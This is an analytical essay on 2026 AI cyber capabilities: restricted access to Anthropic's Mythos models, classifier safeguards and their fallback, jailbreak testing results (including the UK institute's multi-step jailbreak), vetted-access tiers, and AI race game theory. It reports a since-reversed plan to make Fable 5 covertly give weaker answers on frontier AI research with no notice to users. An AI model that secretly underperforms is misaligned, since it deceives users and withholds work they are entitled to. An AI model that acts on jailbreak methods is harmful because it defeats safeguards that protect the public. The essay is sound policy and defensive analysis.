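The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the US administration objected to the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The expansion would have brought the number of organisations with access to roughly 120. In Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic said that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing access for additional parties with the government.

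On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose code would be catastrophic to lose to an attacker, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They span more than 15 countries, and many work in fields the first group had covered thinly, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. In October the company began moving Glasswing's hand-picked members into a tier of its Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply for vetted access.

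### The head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page describes the project's aim as giving defenders a "head start". Anthropic does not think it can keep the capability scarce. Other developers will soon have models that can do the same things, and some may release them without safeguards. If defenders search important software first and fix the flaws they find, an attacker who later gets a similar model will find less to exploit.

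Estimates of how long the head start would last ranged from about six months to two years. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. The policy writer Dean Ball thought it would take one to two years for comparable hacking skills to become generally available.

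The difference matters because repairs are slow. Under the disclosure rules that Anthropic follows, a maintainer normally gets up to 90 days to fix a reported flaw before the details become public, and users may get about another 45 days to install the fix. If a flaw needs all 135 days, defenders must find and report it within the first 45 days of a 180-day head start, or about the first 230 days of a year-long one. Many repairs are faster, and Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take an average of two weeks to patch. But by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

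Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit by itself, which would have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. So the defenders' head start has to last until users have installed the patch. The head start may even cause some attacks in the meantime. The security analyst JD Work, whom Mowshowitz cites, expected hackers with a private stock of zero-days to use them quickly, before somebody patched them.

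Defenders can benefit from fixing only some flaws, because many serious attacks chain several together. One of the model's browser exploits used four. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have fixed a random 60% of the flaws in a program. An attack that needs one particular flaw still has a 40% chance of working. An attack that needs four particular flaws works only if all four remain, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Attackers can look for other chains, so the real benefit would be smaller, but partial repairs can still make attacks that need several flaws much harder.

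### Coverage, leaks and the next model

The plan works only if the partners maintain the software that most needs protecting. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, agrees that starting with the largest vendors was sensible. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the core of Linux, and those vendors maintain a lot of it. Unaided, the model is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise and find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not. The essay therefore asks that academic researchers and specialists also get access, because fifty companies cannot replace them.

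The June expansion partly met this objection by adding utilities and healthcare. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 organisations now had this one. Everyone else depended on a partner to fix the software they used, and then had to install the update themselves.

Wider access also makes leaks more likely, because every new partner adds employees who could leak access and passwords that could be stolen. Partners reach the model through Anthropic or one of three large cloud providers, so Anthropic can cut off a stolen account. Theft of the weights would be much worse, because Anthropic could not cut off the thief. The right number of partners isn't obvious, since adding more gets more important software searched for flaws but also raises the chance that attackers get the model before those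 flaws are fixed.

Even if defenders' first head start goes well, they may need another. Stamos described to Platformer an optimistic case in which AI has just passed human ability and the pool of flaws to find and fix is huge but finite. In his pessimistic case, each new model exposes kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Mowshowitz adds a third possibility, in which attackers can always concentrate on one weak point, so defenders permanently need far greater resources. A single head start is enough only in the optimistic case. In the pessimistic one, developers would have to give defenders a head start with each stronger model, and Mowshowitz presumes that things are at least that bad. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, and companies do have the advantage of being able to search their code before they ship it, but much old software will stay in use for years.

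### What outsiders thought of the decision

The programmer Simon Willison gave the decision qualified support on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted this time. He found that the OpenBSD fix was a recently added line among code about 27 years old. Maintainers of Linux and of the widely used tool curl had also recently described a surge of good AI-written bug reports, after previously getting mostly rubbish. Willison thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, even though he wasn't getting access himself.

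Mowshowitz was more emphatic and called every alternative "vastly worse". But in his earlier post, *Claude Mythos*, he was alarmed that Anthropic's safety policy had not flagged the danger. He was somewhat reassured that the company held back anyway.

Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. He still thought the people panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing. He also thought defenders currently had an advantage, because an AI can find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find one and build an attack. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models became public, which is a reason to use it soon. By June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he was more hostile. He denied that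 Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic could not publish more totals, such as the false-alarm rate in the model's raw output, which the essay on his blog had asked for in April.

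Central bankers mostly accepted the warning and worried about who lacked access to the model. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but saw no governance framework for such models, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). JPMorgan and other large American banks were already trying the model, while some European banks and most of their regulators could not test it.

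Early access protects a bank against hackers and may give it an advantage over its competitors. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access for that reason. On 29 May Bailey said that British banks were still waiting. He told Bloomberg TV, in remarks carried by Reuters, that Anthropic was willing to let them try the model but that the matter had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". When Anthropic announced its expansion four days later, its examples of newly covered industries did not include banking.

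## Releasing a model under safeguards

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has classifiers that stop it from answering certain requests. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights without the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners, at first the members of Project Glasswing. Boaz Barak had suggested something close to this in April.

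Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both versions, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It also planned a third version for a small number of biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. While the model processes the request, a probe checks its activations, the numbers that pass through the network. The probe is a simple detector trained to recognize patterns in those numbers that go with harmful requests, and it needs little enough compute to run on all traffic. When the probe raises a flag, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges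 and on attacks that its automated testers kept generating. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because those would let an attacker do large-scale damage.

If the system blocks the request in one of Anthropic's apps, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Software that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API normally gets a refusal with a reason, but its developer can opt into the same automatic fallback.

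Opus 4.8 is a good model, so an innocent user who trips the classifier still gets a useful answer. An attacker gets only the help that Anthropic already offered to everyone, which is much less than Mythos 5 could give. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox test that had alarmed it in the spring, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), and Opus 4.8 did so in about 9%. Fallback therefore removes most of the marginal risk of a request, provided the system flags it early enough. In another test of exploit writing, the classifiers caught 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 steps on average, so the stronger model had usually already done some of the work.

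Anthropic also keeps all traffic to the two models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, and the company wants to be able to review them together. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person views it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counts the policy among four good reasons for often not using Fable. Anthropic has since exempted some organisations and is preparing to let others store the data in cloud systems they control.

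### The three blocked areas

The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. No rule required Anthropic to add the cybersecurity classifiers. The framework it maintains for regulators has two tiers of cyber risk, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, which is for models that still need people to carry out large operations.

In July Anthropic published a more detailed list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories instead of three. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses and all high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing. Anthropic wants to allow much of the low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of it. It wants to allow all benign uses, such as fixing known flaws or reading security logs, and treats any block of these as a likely false alarm.

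The blocks on low-risk and benign requests come from what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", which lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Searching for vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but let it find the rest. The filter is therefore based on marginal risk, and Anthropic should loosen it as rivals improve. The company uses the same reasoning in a draft scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4. In its example, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious when the flaw became public in December 2021. It would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The principle is sensible, but a classifier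 will struggle to apply it because it's hard to know how difficult a flaw is to find before somebody has found it.

Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of biology questions related to weapons, but Fable 5 sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science.

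The system card describes an exercise that supports the second reason. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks crops. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

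Six teams is a tiny sample, but Anthropic's higher biological threshold is about whether a model can replace scarce experts, and here it apparently did. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. Mowshowitz thinks the model has probably crossed it in substance, whatever the technical definition.

The third area is distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic had previously found large-scale attempts to distill Claude for developers in authoritarian countries. A distilled copy of Fable 5 could be nearly as capable but have no safeguards. When the classifiers detect an attempt at distillation, the user gets answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

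### Hidden limits on AI research

A fourth restriction caused more anger than the other three. Anthropic left it out of the launch announcement but described it in the 319-page system card. Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier models, for example with the systems that train them or the design of AI chips. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's inner workings, and the user would see no notice and get no fallback. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

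Willison (2026) and other bloggers drew attention to the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried to do the same. Some safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic were also angry.

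Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, and requests of this kind now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like the others. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn its limits, so it has to be sturdy. That takes time and catches more innocent requests, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison would have preferred it to drop this category of refusals entirely.

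Mowshowitz accepts the technical reasoning but thinks Anthropic measured the wrong harm. Even if the limits affected only 0.03% of requests, every user who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. This seems right, because a customer can work around a refusal but not an answer that was deliberately weakened without their knowledge.

This restriction also has a different purpose from the others. Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with fewer safeguards. This applies the race argument to what customers may do with a product, and in this case the restriction also protects the product from competition.

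### How hard the safeguards are to break

On 2 June, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it repeated its May warning that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June it wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", explaining only that it had been improving them over the past few months.

Anthropic probably did not build the safeguards in that week. By 5 June outsiders had already made about 100,000 attempts to break a very similar set in a public competition. The two statements may be consistent. On 2 June Anthropic said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and on 9 June it admitted that the new ones were stricter than it would like, so it may have decided to accept safeguards that were strong but imprecise. But it did not say so, and someone who read the 2 June statement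 would not have expected a release seven days later.

The launch announcement reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal one. According to the system card, participants spent nearly all of that time attacking Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that the contestants could not automate their attacks as much as a real attacker might.

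The UK's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautions that the time it needed does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because it was adapting its methods to a new setting.

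Other testers had mixed results, mostly against Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier method to the final version of the safeguards and found a jailbreak that let the model exploit a flaw in Firefox, but it found no universal jailbreak. Two firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to complete any of the tasks they attempted. A partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with no harmful single requests. That is good evidence that the safeguards stop attackers who reuse known jailbreaks, but weak evidence that they stop skilled attackers, given what the institute managed in a few hours.

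Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short, mostly simple hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, both earlier models.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim they are unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Delaying attackers gives Anthropic time to detect them by monitoring stored traffic. The safeguards should therefore work better against criminals who need the model's help repeatedly than against someone who needs only one good answer.

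Safeguards do not protect against theft of the weights. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that US export controls led the company to suspend both models after Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic opened a standing programme for researchers to report jailbreaks.

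### What over-blocking costs

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Very few of those sessions can have been malicious. Suppose that one session in a thousand is malicious, which is surely too high, and that the classifiers catch every one. If they flag 5% of all sessions, only 2% of the flagged sessions are malicious.

Users also vary widely around the average. Someone who drafts contracts may never see a fallback, while a biologist may see one for most work questions, in which case the launch of Fable 5 changed little for them.

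Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Mowshowitz found the block on biology questions sometimes comically broad and was annoyed that Fable 5 would not discuss its own system card. But he thought most complaints made the wrong comparison, because Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5. The realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was using Opus 4.8 all the time. That works as a defence of the launch, but it assumes Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos 5.

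The company soon loosened some of the limits. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September with adjusted safety measures, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before, but they now let the model search source code for vulnerabilities, which was one of the things defenders had most wanted.

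### Checking the user instead of the request

A classifier cannot distinguish a penetration tester from an attacker if both send the same request, so a developer that wants to help the tester needs to vet users before giving them access. OpenAI adopted this approach while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was criticising Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

By May, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for securing critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

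OpenAI illustrates the levels with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a demonstration exploit, standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version. A verified defender who asks for the exploit gets it, to use on a test system. If the defender then asks to try it on a live website, the model declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI continued to block verified defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

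OpenAI's successor to this scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, had a single level of access until October, when the company reorganised it into three. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already widened both the program and access to Mythos 5 through security companies in August.

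| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and other offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
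| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |

The checks become stricter with each tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. In-house teams need proof of their employer's security programme and of their own skill, and every organisation must attest to background checks. The US government helps review each application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members don't need a new approval to use current models at this tier.

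Some applicants may be turned down for reasons that have little to do with their skill or honesty. In an October version of the page, Anthropic wrote that it considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a power company's testers still can't use Mythos for virology. OpenAI keeps some safeguards on for Red members and forbids work on any system without its owner's permission. It restricts Daybreak to a member's internal work, whereas Anthropic also lets approved firms use its models on their customers'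 systems after a separate review.

Both schemes depend on members continuing to behave well after they pass the check, and on nobody stealing their accounts. The risk of theft is presumably why the requirements cover passwords and keys in such detail. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, with some exemptions, so it can watch for misuse.

### Filtering the training of an open model

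A developer that publishes its weights cannot use any of these measures on downloaded copies, but it can try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model from the start. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

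The filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new model's other improvements over its predecessor had added. One likely reason the reduction wasn't larger is that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general ability in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot could not remove that ability without ruining the product. People can also fine-tune an open model on the missing material, so even this reduction may not last in the copies that attackers use.

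Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later the model led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The filtering evidently did not stop the model from being competitive, which may encourage other developers to try filtering. But a cut from 90.5% to 81% is only modest protection against attackers.

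### The arrangements in December 2026

OpenAI, too, released a model whose hacking skills it considered very dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its safeguards and released the model widely, but planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue.

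The current models follow the same pattern. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 through all three tiers of its verification program. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the public under standard safeguards and relaxes them only for members of Daybreak Red. It also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Red members need separate approval to use.

The two companies now treat independent researchers differently. A freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards for defensive work. At OpenAI, the same person can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models but not on GPT-6.2.

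## The charge that the reasoning is self-fulfilling

Some critics say that AI companies help create the danger they warn about. The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defines it as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He imagines a healthy bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, no bank can pay everyone at once, and the bank fails. Merton adds that the prophet will then cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. In another of his examples, which is closer to an AI race, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable, each arms against the other, and the growing stockpiles help bring the war about.

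People now use the phrase more loosely, for any belief that people make true by acting on it, even if it might have come true anyway. Under Merton's definition, a critic also has to show that things would have gone differently without the belief. Merton gives an example of how to test this. White American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so many did break strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. But in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

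A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". People who warn about AI usually hope for this.

Critics make three charges that are easy to run together:

- Developers who believe that others will build dangerous AI build it themselves for that reason. This is an objection to the race argument.
- A company that announces a dangerous capability prompts rivals and governments to seek it. This is an objection to the release argument as companies practise it, because they withhold models publicly and explain why.
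- A company that restricts a model stops outsiders from testing the claim that justifies the restriction. This is also an objection to the release argument, but it does not describe a self-fulfilling belief, since a false claim stays false when nobody can test it.

Few of these critics use the word "self-fulfilling", but Amodei uses it to criticize a different view. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same essay describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". These views are consistent, because the arrival of a technology is different from the disaster it might cause. But if expecting doom can help bring it about, the same is presumably true of expecting a race.

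(A separate hypothesis, which the researcher Alex Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment, is that models learn to behave badly from text about dangerous AI in their training data.)

### "If we don't do it, somebody else will"

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made the charge about beliefs in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca. Krueger thinks the heads of the AI companies are frightened of what they are a few years from building and would like somebody to defuse the race. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can. He suggested controlling computer chips, because the race could not continue at anything like its current pace without huge numbers of them and the energy to run them. Krueger treats the belief as one cause among several, since he also named other motives, including money and, for some people in the industry,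 a wish to see AI replace humanity.

The history of the leading companies gives the charge some support, because distrust of existing developers helped produce new ones. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email made public in their later lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a more careful company, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, describes how the company's determination to be first drove it to train ever larger models, and how its rivals followed.

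By Merton's standard, though, this history is weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy than it seems. In 2015 Google already owned DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build human-level AI, so Altman was right that somebody else was trying. The belief probably added competitors and sped up the work. It is much harder to say whether powerful AI would have come anyway, perhaps ten years later.

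Other critics think talk of a race is itself harmful. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and set off a real race between states. They wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to the fatalism, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Anthropic partly agrees, and said in June that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, is "not inevitable".

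A race that starts from a mistaken belief may continue after the belief is corrected. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, which the United States began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project once its original reason no longer applied, but the work continued.

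### A game with two developers

A small game shows when beliefs about a rival can decide the outcome. Two developers each choose whether to build a dangerous system, without knowing the other's choice. If neither builds, each gets 4. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 2. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Let p be the probability that the rival builds. A developer who builds can expect

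2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p,

and one who refrains can expect

0p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p.

Building is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, that is, when p, the probability that the other developer builds, is above one third. Two developers who trust each other therefore both refrain and get 4. If each thinks the other is more than one-third likely to build, both build and get 2. Either way, each sees the other do what it expected. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, and it fits the charge well because neither developer wants to build if the other won't.

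Having more rivals makes trust much harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals and thinks each has only a 10% chance of building, independently of the others. The chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, which is just over the threshold if one builder is enough to leave everyone else with 0. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had something like this in mind when he dismissed Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated slowdown. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was "zero chance" of one, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

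If the lone builder's payoff rises from 3 to 5, building brings 5 − 3p and refraining still brings 4 − 4p, so building is better by 1 + p whatever the developer believes about the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers build and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both refrained. Trust doesn't help, because each would gain by building even if it were certain the other would not.

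The opposite change also makes beliefs irrelevant. If the lone builder's payoff is 3 again, but a race makes both developers so careless that each gets −1 if both build, then refraining is better by 1 whatever the rival does.

| Version of the game | If the rival refrains: build / refrain | If the rival builds: build / refrain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 / 4 | 2 / 0 | Build only if the rival is more than one-third likely to |
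| Bigger prize for building alone | 5 / 4 | 2 / 0 | Always build |
| A race ruins both | 3 / 4 | −1 / 0 | Never build |

So the charge holds only in the first version, where each company would hold back if it believed the others would. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as the second, where each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. If that is right, critics won't help by telling the companies to change their beliefs, because the companies need a law or treaty that changes the payoffs. If the first version is closer, they need only good evidence that the others are holding back.

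It isn't obvious which version is closer to reality, and people in the same company may disagree. The payoff for building alone combines the profit and power of being first with the chance of a disaster that also hurts the builder. Someone who worries a lot about disaster should put it below 4, and someone who thinks the danger is manageable may put it above. The change between the two versions is gradual. If the lone builder gets x, with x below 4, a developer should build once it thinks the probability that its rival will build is above (4 − x)/(6 − x). A large enough prize can therefore make a slight suspicion sufficient reason to build. At x = 3.9, the threshold is about 5%.

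*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyzes a richer version in which teams can't refrain from building AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability equal to the winner's s. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

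When two teams know each other's capability and one leads by an amount d, the trailing team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever s is greater than d/e, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can choose no more safety than that. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster only to 60%.

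In this model every team builds, so it makes no difference whether a team thinks its rivals will. What matters is how close the rivals are and how much the team would hate to see them win. Surprisingly, risk in the model also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, which is a problem for a company that wants to warn the world about what its model can do.

### Warnings that attract attention

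The best-known example of a warning that backfired comes from a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the fall of the Taliban. Al-Qaeda never managed a biological attack, but the memo shows that a public warning can at least give someone the idea.

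The closest case in AI is GPT-2. Clark suspected that its slow release led others to copy it. Without OpenAI's announcement, the Brown students might have built their copy later or not at all.

Anthropic has long taken this risk seriously, as its delay in releasing the first Claude showed. More recently, it removed material from an outside report for a similar reason. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If facts about a company's progress can accelerate its rivals, announcing a breakthrough in hacking probably can too.

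How much an announcement encourages others to build the same capability depends on what they learn from it. Anthropic did not publish instructions for reproducing Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which had come with general improvements that every leading developer was already pursuing. So rivals learned mainly that the capability was within reach and valuable. A company a few months behind may have learned little that it would not soon have found out anyway, while a government that had paid no attention to AI and hacking may have learned a great deal.

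Secrecy would have been hard to keep, because Anthropic needed dozens of partners to search their software, and maintainers would have noticed a sudden flood of good reports about serious flaws. Secrecy would also have denied everyone else a reason to prepare. Axios reported that the April announcement pushed the Trump administration, which had resisted regulating AI, into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. That is the kind of response one would hope for from a suicidal prophecy, a warning meant to prevent what it predicts. But the announcement could easily have spurred on attackers and rivals as well as alerting defenders and officials, and the net result depends on what each group then did.

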